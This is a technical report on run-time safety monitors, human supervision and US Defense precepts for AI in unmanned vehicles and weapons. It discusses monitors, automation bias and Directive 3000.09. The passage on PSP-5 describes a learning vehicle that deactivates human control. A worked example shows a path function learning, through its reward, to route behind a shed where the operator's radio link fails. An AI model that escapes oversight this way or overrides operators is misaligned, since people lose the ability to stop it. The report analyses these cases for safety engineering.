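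A monitor that prevents every collision can still make the vehicle useless by stopping it too often. Suppose raindrops cause one false reading in 10,000, and each false reading stops the vehicle. At ten readings a second, a ten-minute journey contains 6,000 readings, so the vehicle makes an average of 0.6 needless stops per journey. If the designers require two successive readings before a stop and the errors are independent, the average falls to 0.00006. The second reading takes another tenth of a second, so the vehicle needs 1 metre more to stop. In heavy rain, though, false readings probably come in groups, so the improvement would be smaller.

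ASTM recommends that designers define an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent frequent switching between the two controllers. Such switching can easily occur if the learned function keeps commanding full speed towards a parked lorry. The monitor brakes until the vehicle is slightly slower and its state is recoverable again, then the learned function accelerates and the monitor brakes again, so the vehicle approaches the lorry in jerks. Designers can prevent this by making the backup keep control until the vehicle has stopped or the road is clear, but every intervention then lasts longer.

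Another solution is to change the command as little as possible. An active set invariance filter, as Hobbs and colleagues call it, solves a small optimisation problem at every step. If u is the learned function's command, the filter finds the command w that

minimises (w − u)² while keeping the next state in R

Suppose the faster supply vehicle is 17 metres from an object, travels at 10 metres per second and receives a command to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. The switching rule requires 17.08 metres for this command, so it rejects the command and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The filter instead reduces the acceleration to about 1.74 metres per second squared. This makes the ride smoother, but the filter's calculation is harder to verify and depends on the same measurements and brake model as the switching rule.

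### When stopping is dangerous

A ground vehicle's backup manoeuvre is usually to stop, but a stationary vehicle can also be a hazard. If the faster supply vehicle is 8 metres from a railway crossing when the monitor triggers the brakes, it stops 7.5 metres past the crossing's near edge, possibly on the rails. The designers therefore have to ensure that the backup manoeuvre cannot end on the crossing.

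The monitor must then decide at least 15.5 metres before the crossing whether there is room to drive across. After that point, driving across is the only safe backup, and if something then blocks the crossing, no backup works. Designers can shorten the stretch where the vehicle can't stop in time by making it approach more slowly, since at 3 metres per second it needs only about 2 metres to stop. A lower speed is often a better safeguard than a more sophisticated backup because it leaves the vehicle more options.

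Several monitors can also require different manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area. One experimental design deals with the most critical danger first, so the aircraft may leave the area while it climbs. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs much more and takes longer to develop. Separate monitors are easier to verify one by one, but engineers still need to verify the rule that chooses between them.

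### What a simple monitor can recognise

The scanner in the faster supply vehicle detects objects at least 30 centimetres tall. It cannot distinguish a person from a crate, but this matters less than in the original design. The monitor intervenes only when something is in the lane within the stopping distance, and a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second should not hit either one. The learned detector can still recognise a crate beside the lane from far away and keep the vehicle moving.

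The monitor fails to detect a person lying on the road whose body is less than 30 centimetres high. Only the learned detector might recognise this person from camera images. If the designers connect the monitor to that detector, the switching rule can stay the same, but the guarantee then depends on the network. The vehicle will not brake for a person whom the network misses, and the proof about recoverable states does not account for this failure.

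ASTM requires the monitor to receive only assured data, and the input manager has to check everything else first. For example, it can reject a compass heading above 360 degrees, or a distance that changes from 40 metres to 10 in a tenth of a second. These checks catch impossible or inconsistent values but miss plausible errors, such as a network classifying the road as empty in every picture.

A second sensor helps if it fails in different circumstances from the first. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one person in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same person only once in a million. But suppose all the misses occur in fog, which is present for one person in 100, and each sensor then misses one person in ten. Each still misses one in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same person once in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if their errors were independent. Keeping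 the vehicle off the road in fog would prevent these misses.

Limits on place and time are useful because a monitor can enforce them without recognising objects or people. If the owner fences the road and keeps it closed to people at night, the monitor can restrict fast driving to that road and those hours by checking the vehicle's position and the time. The designers still need a margin for position errors and somebody to make sure the gate is locked.

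These limits do not help where the system's purpose is recognition, as with the Navy's delivery robots. Similarly, no simple rule applied to camera images identifies a lawful military target. A monitor can restrict where and when a system acts on its learned judgement, but it can't check whether that judgement is correct.

The limits have to come from hazard analysis. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) applied the systems approach behind STPA to a neural-network autopilot for formation flight, to identify safety constraints for a run-time monitor that prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area. If the analysts overlook a hazard, the monitor will not guard against it.

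### Flights with learned controllers

NASA had flown adaptive neural networks before ASTM wrote its standard. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes test flights from 2006 to 2008 that compared an aircraft's performance with and without a network that adapted during flight, including when the aircraft had structural problems or control-surface faults. NASA used both pilots' ratings and performance measurements. The project revealed unpredictable control behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions, and in 2009 NASA began another project that put more emphasis on simplicity and verification. These flights are a reason to want a monitor, because a network that adapts to damage is most useful in the conditions that are hardest to test beforehand.

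A later NASA campaign tested run-time assurance itself. Ancel (2024) describes flights in which onboard software detected and assessed several hazards and, in some tests, commanded manoeuvres to avoid them. Those tests covered more than the monitor, because the aircraft also had to carry out the recovery in time.

The most extensive experience with modern learned controllers comes from the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits to keep it within a safe operating range. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s and left its core unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft for machine learning in 2022.

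According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and flew against a crewed F-16 less than a year after installing the first AI agents. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and later flew nose-to-nose encounters in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Pilots on board could take over, but an aircraft at that speed covers 2,000 feet in little more than a second, which leaves little time to do so.

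The flights show that engineers can change a learned controller quickly while an old monitor stays in place, which is the main practical attraction of run-time assurance. Edwards Air Force Base describes them as proof that "non-deterministic" AI can be used safely in aerospace, but they do not establish a low accident rate. The software changed between flights, and even if one version had completed all 21 without a failure, that record would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of up to 13% per flight.

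The school continued this work in April 2026 with two test programmes. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports eight flights in one programme, with an AI agent controlling the X-62A using data from a real sensor instead of simulated data. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026) reports that the other programme included a third party's autonomous agent and enhanced safety rules to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users. The Air Force's announcement gives no results for those rules. To judge them, engineers would need to know how often the rules intervened, how often they did so unnecessarily, and whether the aircraft ever crossed a limit.

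## Can a human operator make up for what analysis cannot show?

A run-time monitor can keep the Navy's delivery robots on the footpath, but it cannot check whether they have approached the right recipient, which a human operator often can. Operators add protection only if they have enough time to act, information that the learned function has not distorted, and a real ability to disagree with the function's output.

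### Three ways to involve a person

A person can approve each action before the system carries it out (human in the loop), supervise the system while it acts and stop it if necessary (human on the loop), or start the task and take no further part in it (human out of the loop). The July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the first two terms to categories the Pentagon uses for weapons.

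| Arrangement | Usual name | Nearest Pentagon category | In the supply vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | in the loop | semi-autonomous | the operator accepts or rejects each route |
| Supervision | on the loop | operator-supervised autonomous | the operator watches the journey and can stop it |
| No involvement | out of the loop | autonomous | the operator only starts the journey |

"Semi-autonomous" has a different meaning in MIL-STD-882E, where it describes software that leaves time for an independent safeguard to act.

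Whether an operator must approve attacks or only supervise them may depend on policy as much as on engineering. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission with an operator only supervising, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision to attack. A commander could presumably stop requiring the operator's approval without changing the drone's software. The safety case could then no longer rely on that approval, even though all the software's test results would still be valid.

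### How approval changes the required analysis

Suppose the faster supply vehicle's path function also chooses the route, and a wrong route could kill someone. Giving a supervisor a stop button leaves the function's software criticality index at 1. If an operator has to approve each route and several independent safeguards cover each hazard, the function moves to control category 3 and its index becomes 2, a level that does not require code analysis.

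Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend this change. They note that many current AI systems contain nothing that actively reduces the learned function's autonomy, so designers have to add the approval step deliberately.

The approver can be software. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide uses "control entity" for a human or software with authority to command an unmanned system, and "operator" only for a human control entity. A programme that claims credit for human judgement therefore has to specify an operator as the approver.

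The approval must also be independent of the function. If the operator sees only a line on a map, and the map omits the parked lorries, the operator will repeat the path function's mistake. Nagy and Sivapragasam's table of stakeholders describes the military user as someone who assumes the AI system is safe and does not know how little safety rigor went into it. A user who assumes the system is safe has little reason to reject a route.

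### Two seconds at 10 metres per second

Suppose the supervisor of the faster vehicle needs 2 seconds from the moment a person steps onto the road until the brakes begin to act. At 10 metres per second, the vehicle covers 20 metres in that time and another 12.5 metres while braking, so it needs 32.5 metres to stop, compared with 15.5 metres with the automatic monitor.

If a person steps out 25 metres ahead, the monitor stops the vehicle more than 8 metres short of them. Under the supervisor's control, the brakes begin to act 5 metres before the person, and the vehicle hits them at √(10² − 2 × 4 × 5), or about 7.7 metres per second. If the person steps out 20 metres ahead, the vehicle under the supervisor's control hits them at full speed. To stop within 15.5 metres, the supervised vehicle could travel at no more than 5.7 metres per second. A video link with a half-second delay would add another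 5 metres to the stopping distance at full speed.

Two seconds is also optimistic for somebody who has been watching a machine drive. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control from an automated car. Nothing urgent was happening, so people would probably react faster in an emergency, but the range is too wide for a single figure to describe human response well.

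An operator who approves a route before departure can study it for two minutes without using up any stopping distance, because the vehicle is parked. The operator may also know that a school class is visiting the site that morning, which no sensor on the vehicle could detect. But the operator can base the approval only on what they know at the time. If a fire alarm sends the staff onto the road five minutes later, the vehicle will already be 3 kilometres into the approved route.

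Just Security describes a military version of this problem. A commander approves a drone swarm's attack on a particular tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may then search for individual tanks, because the commander's judgement concerned a formation that no longer exists.

### Do operators reject bad advice?

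Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking it against other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the students knew the gauges were always correct.

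Suppose the path function proposes a dangerous route on one journey in 1,000. If the operator accepts 10% of these routes, one gets through in every 10,000 journeys. If the operator accepts 65%, as the students did with wrong instructions, one gets through in about every 1,500. The control category is the same in both cases because it depends on the arrangement, not on how well the operator performs.

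Professional training doesn't remove automation bias, although students in a laboratory may be more trusting than trained staff. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and their average score was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the doctors whose advice had no errors. The doctors had over an hour for the six cases, so lack of time is not the only cause of automation bias.

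*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports the experiment closest to an armed unmanned system. More than 500 people took part in two simulated drone missions. They briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to say which kind an unmarked picture was and whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and when it disagreed, participants usually changed their decision. About 70% of their first answers were right, but only about 50% of their final answers were, which is no better than guessing. Because the brief display left people unsure of their own answers, the result applies mainly to operators who have poor information of their own.

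Automation bias seems to depend on how much people know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust its advice slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew more.

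A more reliable learned function can make its operator less attentive. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening baggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. An operator who approves 50 routes a day and meets a dangerous one every 20 days has a much harder task than either group, because only one route in 1,000 is dangerous. Airports insert artificial images of weapons into screeners' X-ray pictures to keep the screeners alert and measure how much they miss. The supply vehicle's owner could do the same by adding deliberately bad routes to the operator's queue and counting how many the operator rejects.

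### One operator, several vehicles

Unmanned systems save labour mainly when one person looks after several of them. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight, with 8, 12 or 16 missiles at a time. With 16, their performance fell significantly on three measures, and so did their awareness of the situation. The results suggested that performance declines once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

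Suppose each supply vehicle needs the operator's help for 15 seconds every five minutes, or 5% of the time. Fourteen vehicles would then reach the 70% limit. Ten would take up only 50% of the operator's time, but a vehicle that needs help would still find the operator busy with another one 45% of the time. That would add at least 7.5 seconds to its wait on average, and a vehicle at full speed travels 75 metres in that time. One operator can therefore run ten such vehicles if the vehicles can safely stand still while they wait, but cannot be the safeguard against a collision for any of them.

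One person can supervise many more machines when each needs very little help. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams and colleagues report that one person supervised such a swarm in field exercises, although the estimated workload sometimes crossed the threshold for overload. That person set tasks for groups of robots and did not check each robot's decisions, so the study is stronger evidence that one person can manage a large fleet than that human supervision works as a safeguard.

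### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is a US air defence system that detects missiles and aircraft, classifies them and fires interceptors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March, and both crew members were killed. The second was a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot was killed on 2 April.

In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria for this class covered missiles worldwide, though they could have been limited to the threat from Iraq. The battery received no reply to its electronic request for identification. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for one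 of the two identification modes. The crew also lacked a full picture of the airspace because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The crew decided to launch the missile, but they had little time. They believed that a missile was coming towards them, and the evidence on their screens supported the wrong classification. The board also found that Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that this crew's training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

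The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions about Patriot in 2005. It described the operating procedure as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If such a system misclassified one sortie in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. The panel recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which it recognised would require changes to the software, displays and training.

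### When human control helps

People can use context that designers never gave the machine. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve many more, and correctly reported a false alarm. His reasoning could not have come from any rule in the warning system, but one case cannot show how often operators do this.

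Another reason for human control is responsibility. If a commander has approved an attack, a court or a superior can ask what the commander knew and why the attack went ahead. An operator who can abort also limits the damage when an error lasts for some time, such as a drone circling the wrong building for ten minutes.

Both advantages disappear if the operator could not realistically have intervened. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that responsibility for an accident may then fall on a person who had little control over the system. The operator in the Tempe crash pleaded guilty to endangerment, although the software had not warned her when it delayed braking. Nominal supervision can also hide a risk from the people who accept that risk. A manager who reads "the operator can stop the vehicle at any time" may see no need to pay for an automatic monitor, even though the operator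 would need twice the distance to stop the vehicle.

Military planners have the opposite worry, that human approval makes a force too slow. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, describes a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without disclosing it publicly. The doctrine describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of future wars may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true if the doctrine is about the future and the official was describing current practice.

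The speed of an incoming missile is a good reason not to require approval for each interception. But a supervisor who is too slow to approve a shot will usually be too slow to stop one, so speed does not justify relying on supervision instead. When a decision allows minutes, as with the supply vehicle's route or an attack on a fixed building, the delay for approval matters little, and approval lets the operator use knowledge that the system lacks.

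### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on human control of weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the supply vehicle, even if an army owns the yard.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Designers of both must ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force, but a person does not have to approve every shot. Just Security notes that the quoted phrase has no agreed definition, and that the United States described it in 2016 as deliberately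 flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask the operator for further input. The weapon's controls must show the system's status, make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take, and let trained operators switch functions on and off. However, the directive sets no minimum response time.

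Before fielding, the weapon must go through realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, including analysis of unanticipated behaviour. The directive also requires safety work under MIL-STD-882E and tests of later changes to check that they have not weakened critical safety features. New operating states may need additional tests, and changes to the table of transitions between states may require new operational tests of the whole system. This last provision fits pre-programmed logic better than learned functions. For example, retraining the supply vehicle's person detector would leave all 20 cells of its transition table unchanged. For such retraining, a weapon programme would have to rely on the general duty to test changes, which does not specify how much testing is enough.

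Autonomous weapons also need two reviews by senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second review, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The weapon needs new reviews if a substantial change to its algorithm takes it outside the original approval.

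Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if they select only materiel as targets. A system with Patriot's task could fall under this exemption, although Patriot's record shows that supervision is hard in these conditions. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need.

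Breaking Defense reported that experts welcomed the 2023 revision's flowchart and new working group as helpful to programmes, and that the revision imposed no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the Pentagon was serious about having a policy, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

It is uncertain how closely programmes follow such policies. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office questioned officials from ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The directive requires a monitoring regime before fielding for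 any autonomous weapon that needs senior review. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage and may not need such a review, so the survey does not prove any violation.

### The directive at the end of 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

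The Pentagon had apparently not published the update by early December. That month, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on plans for a new command that would bring together the services' drone efforts and begin operating by October 2027. Her article lists the coming milestones and mentions no revised directive, but this is only weak evidence because the article is about the command. The Pentagon could also have revised the directive without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April. The January 2023 edition therefore appears to be the latest public one, and its requirements for human judgment, testing and senior review are the ones outsiders can check.

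## What do the US precepts require of AI decisions, and where do they fall short?

Unlike Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's safety precepts apply to all its unmanned systems, armed or not. They are guidance, and a programme may depart from them if it records its engineering reasons and gets approval from the official who accepts the system's risks.

### From the 2007 guide to the 2021 guide

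The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) contains 30 precepts: 6 for programme managers, 5 for operators and 19 for designers. None deals with machine learning. The guide uses the term "authorized entity" for whoever or whatever controls the system, to allow for the possibility that people might one day hand over control completely.

The team that listed the six gaps in 2016 presented draft wording for new precepts at a robotics conference in 2018. In *Unmanned System Safety Precepts*, Alex (2018) criticised the existing guidance for allowing autonomous systems to take over any function. In a nearly identical set of slides with the same title, Demmick and Fornoff (2018) called the available methods for reducing AI risk "at best immature".

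The new guide is dated August 2021, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2022) announced its release on 25 January 2022. The guide has 36 precepts: 9 for programme managers, 12 for operators and 15 for designers. The operators' list more than doubled because it now covers what a person must be able to do with a system that acts on its own, such as abort its mission or stop it from learning. Programme managers must build the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI into their safety work, including one that requires people to be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

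The 2021 guide replaces the "authorized entity" with a control entity, which can be a person or software. A command entity, who is always a person, grants and withdraws that entity's control.

### States and modes before and after

The 2007 guide treated a state as a subset of a mode. In the 2021 guide, a combination of modes corresponds to a set of states, some of which may be safe while others are not. For example, the supply vehicle's transit mode is safe when the latest scanner report is "clear" and hazardous when it is "person".

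The precepts themselves changed as follows:

| Subject | 2007 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Changing modes | DSP-7: start in the intended state, change modes verifiably, prevent hazardous combinations | DSP-7: the same |
| Lost radio link | DSP-14: go to a predetermined and expected state | DSP-11: go to a preconfigured safe state after this or any other safety-significant failure |
| Content of critical software | DSP-9: only required and intended functions | no equivalent precept |
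| Separation of software | a note to DSP-9: may be necessary | DSP-9: separate safety-significant software as appropriate |
| Learning | none | OSP-11 and DSP-13 |

Demmick complained in 2016 that the guidance concentrated on pre-programmed transitions. DSP-7 is the precept most relevant to that complaint, and its wording is the same in both editions except that "shall" became "should". The Department of Defense acknowledges in the 2021 guide that learning machines may create new states and even new modes, which makes thorough analysis by standard methods difficult. DSP-7 contains no method for finding states that nobody has listed.

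Under the revised explanatory notes to DSP-7, an operator, or a state that people have approved beforehand, should confirm when learning is switched on or off. Changes that the machine has learned must leave it in its intended safe states and modes. The 2007 guide warned that somebody might load new software in the field and that an incomplete or incompatible version might fail during a change of mode. This warning also applies to a retrained network, which is a new software load.

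The 2007 version of DSP-9 was meant to remove dead code, which is code left in a product that nobody intended to run. The Department of Defense cited the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that contained code reused from earlier models and gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. A neural network could hardly satisfy that precept, because nobody can tell which of its constants serve only required and intended functions. The 2021 guide drops the requirement without explaining why, which leaves no precept about what a learned function may contain.

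### The AI precepts by purpose

PSP-9 controls whether a programme may use unpredictable software. Programme managers should ensure that systems with "unpredictable, nondeterministic behavior" are employed safely and comply with policy. They have to estimate how much the behaviour varies in a particular environment and mission, and the Department of Defense warns that a lack of clarity will raise the assessed risk. This rule is sensible because a function gets a worse rating if its developer cannot explain its behaviour, instead of being presumed safe.

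PSP-9 is best read as covering frozen networks, despite the word "nondeterministic". Under the guide's definition, software is nondeterministic if it can give different answers on different executions of the same scenario. Two journeys past the same pedestrian are the same scenario, but the camera takes slightly different pictures each time, so even a frozen person detector may give different answers. The notes to PSP-9 also refer to systems with AI in general.

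PSP-5 requires that the system never override human control or refuse a person's request to regain it. The stated reason is that the machine's goals may diverge from those of the people in charge. The Department of Defense considers it "completely unknown" whether designers can achieve full autonomy while preventing this. In one of its examples, a vehicle that is learning to get around obstructions deactivates human control and has a collision that the operator could have prevented.

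DSP-2 suggests that PSP-5 allows a safety monitor to enforce a rule people have approved, such as braking when the operator drives towards a wall, although PSP-5 taken literally would forbid this too. Under DSP-2, the system carries out only valid commands, and the 2021 notes add that it cannot violate predefined rules. The 2007 notes had no such restriction, and gave the example of a vehicle that drives off a cliff on command if its designers defined the command as valid. PSP-5 would still forbid a learned function from ignoring the operator based on criteria it has learned and people have not approved.

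OSP-6 requires that the operator know, in every phase of a mission, when the system is using autonomous behaviours. Labels on the controls, training, or diagrams in the manual can be enough to meet this requirement. An operator who has read such a label knows that a learned function chose the route, but not whether the route is dangerous.

The guide's rules on learning mode come from two precepts. OSP-11 lets the operator switch learning mode off, and its notes warn that switching it back on may change the system's behaviour in unknown ways. DSP-13 bars unvalidated behaviour from safety functions. Validation must be as rigorous as for any other software with the same criticality index.

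DSP-7 and DSP-9 concern the structure around the AI. DSP-9 calls for separating safety-significant software physically and functionally, to protect it from other programs and to keep nondeterministic behaviour within limits. For example, a ground vehicle could run its rollover-prevention checks on a different processor from its autonomous navigation.

DSP-14 limits autonomous target selection to targets that an authorised person has defined in advance. The notes recommend that each authorisation expire after a time suited to the mission, which would help in the earlier case of the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. If the system detects a fault in its target classification, it should alert the operator and stop selecting targets. This safeguard does not cover a classifier that works normally but gives a wrong answer, because there is no fault to detect.

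### Four precepts in the supply yard

The supply vehicle's corrected transition table satisfies most of DSP-7. The vehicle starts in parked with its brake on, and it cannot reach transit while the latest report is "person". But according to the notes, a system should also enter a safe state if it unexpectedly loses communications for a set time. The table has no event for this, so it doesn't specify what the vehicle does if the radio link fails while the operator is driving it.

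The designers can add a fifth event, "link lost", which leaves a parked vehicle parked and switches it to stopped from any other mode. The table then has 25 cells, and the analyst has 10 × 5 = 50 steps to check. None of the new entries leads to transit, so the hazardous combination is still unreachable. Applying DSP-7 has revealed an omission, but the check would give the same result even if the person detector missed every second pedestrian.

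PSP-5 is harder to satisfy than it seems, because the operator can lose control of the vehicle for part of a journey even if the override button works in every mode and the software never refuses it. Suppose the reward for the path function is 10 points minus 1 for each second of delay, and the operator often stops the vehicle near the canteen, which delays each journey by an average of 4 seconds. Another route is 2 seconds longer and passes behind a steel shed that blocks the radio. The canteen route scores 6 points and the shed route 8, so training favours the shed route. Nobody can stop the vehicle while it is behind the shed, although the function has not disabled anything.

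The new "link lost" event may remove this advantage, depending on the time limit. If the vehicle needs 4 seconds to pass the shed and the limit is 2 seconds, it stops behind the shed and arrives late, so the route scores badly. With a limit of 5 seconds, it passes the shed without stopping and the route still scores 8. Analysts who apply PSP-5 therefore need to examine which behaviour earns a high reward, as well as whether the button works.

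DSP-9 matters more for the faster vehicle, whose monitor must act 15.5 metres before an obstacle. If the monitor shares a processor with the neural networks and has to wait half a second for them, the vehicle travels another 5 metres and needs 20.5 metres to stop. A separate processor prevents this delay and also protects the monitor's data. The Department of Defense describes a research aircraft whose flight control computer crashed on the ground, the day before a flight, because other code had overwritten safety data. But separation does not correct a wrong answer, so if the person detector wrongly reports "clear", the transition logic still receives the message and acts on it.

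Under DSP-13, the vehicle whose detection threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.70 among crates may store the new threshold but not use it before validation. The notes recommend a functional hazard analysis before a programme introduces AI, to confine learning to defined, deterministic and verifiable limits.

The designers can set such a limit on the threshold by letting it fall but never rise above 0.5. Any picture that scores above 0.5 also scores above every lower threshold, so the vehicle still stops whenever it would have before. Learning can then cause more needless stops but no additional missed people, and the earlier tests for missed people remain valid. Retraining the network has no comparable limit, because it changes the scores themselves.

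The notes to DSP-13 also suggest rejecting any prediction outside the model's confidence boundaries and passing the decision to a person. The supply vehicle could refer every score between 0.3 and 0.7 to the operator. If the vehicle waits for the operator's answer, this would catch the person behind the lorry who scored 0.4, but it would still miss the visitor in a dark coat who scored 0.1, because that score looks like a confident finding that nobody is there.

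### Did the precepts close the gap?

The 2016 gap concerned the analysis of AI software, but most of the new precepts limit the harm AI can do without requiring anyone to analyse it. They isolate the AI, keep a person in charge and restrict its use of what it has learned. The Department of Defense states that an accepted verification and validation process for AI functions is outside the guide's scope. The Department claims only that the guide helps identify functions that are particularly hard to verify and makes their use safer.

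This leaves the problem open, as a chart in the guide shows. The chart arranges systems by their ability to make decisions. It lists simple data processing as "verifiable", expert systems, which apply rules written by people, as "formally verifiable", and the simpler form of AI-based autonomy as "partially verifiable". It lists the most advanced form, which it calls cognitive, as "TBD" (to be determined).

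The version Alex presented in 2018 rated machine learning "non-verifiable". The later rating is more favorable, but the guide does not explain which part of an AI function engineers can verify, or how. The rating may have changed only because the final chart refers to AI instead of machine learning, and AI includes some methods that are easier to check.

The guide also rates existing methods more highly than the evidence supports. It treats the level of rigor tasks and testing as enough for now, although they will probably become insufficient as autonomous software grows. If Nagy and Sivapragasam are right that probably nobody can complete all the index 1 tasks for a learned function, the most critical learned functions cannot meet DSP-13's condition, and a programme has the same options as it would without the precept.

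The precepts describe a workable design for functions that designers can surround with conventional software, such as the supply vehicle's path function, so they fill much of the gap there. But a programme could follow all 36 precepts and still have no accepted way to show that the person detector finds people often enough.

### May AI fire a weapon?

DSP-4 is meant to prevent the unintended release of weapons and other hazardous energy. Its notes list bomb racks, rocket motor circuits and similar systems, and state that these "cannot be controlled by AI functionality". However, OSP-8 allows a control entity to consent to firing if an operator has set or verified the criteria beforehand. A control entity can be software, and the definition does not exclude AI, so OSP-8 appears to permit AI control that DSP-4 rules out.

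The two are compatible if AI only finds and proposes a target, and conventional software then compares the situation with the operator's criteria, such as place and time, and sends the commands to arm and fire. The notes to OSP-6 support this reading, because they say that AI should not control the functions for engaging and firing.

The stricter reading of DSP-4 is better, because a looser one would make the sentence in OSP-6 meaningless. The looser reading is still possible. DSP-4 is about unintended release, so it might only prevent AI from bypassing safety devices and leave it free to give an intended order to fire. Some of the notes fit this reading, such as the one that AI should not subvert the safety features for arming.

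DSP-4 adds a further safeguard by requiring separate messages to arm and fire a weapon, and "both messages should not originate within the UxS launching platform" (UxS means unmanned system). This could mean that neither message may come from the platform, or only that they may not both come from it. An example in the Department of Defense's 2007 guide favours the second interpretation, because a position check on the aircraft prevents arming outside a chosen area and a different entity sends the command to fire. Under either interpretation, AI on board a drone could not arm and fire a weapon without a message from outside.

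Even the strict reading leaves AI with a great deal of influence. Suppose an operator authorises a drone to attack a missile launcher inside a certain square kilometre before 14:20. A network scores every vehicle it detects, and conventional software fires if the place and time are right and the score is above 0.95. The conventional software sends the command, but the network's score determines which vehicle the drone hits within that area and period, so the drone would attack a bus there that scored 0.96. The guide does not define what it means for AI to "control" a weapon, so a programme could claim that this design complies with DSP-4.

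### Two definitions of a safe state

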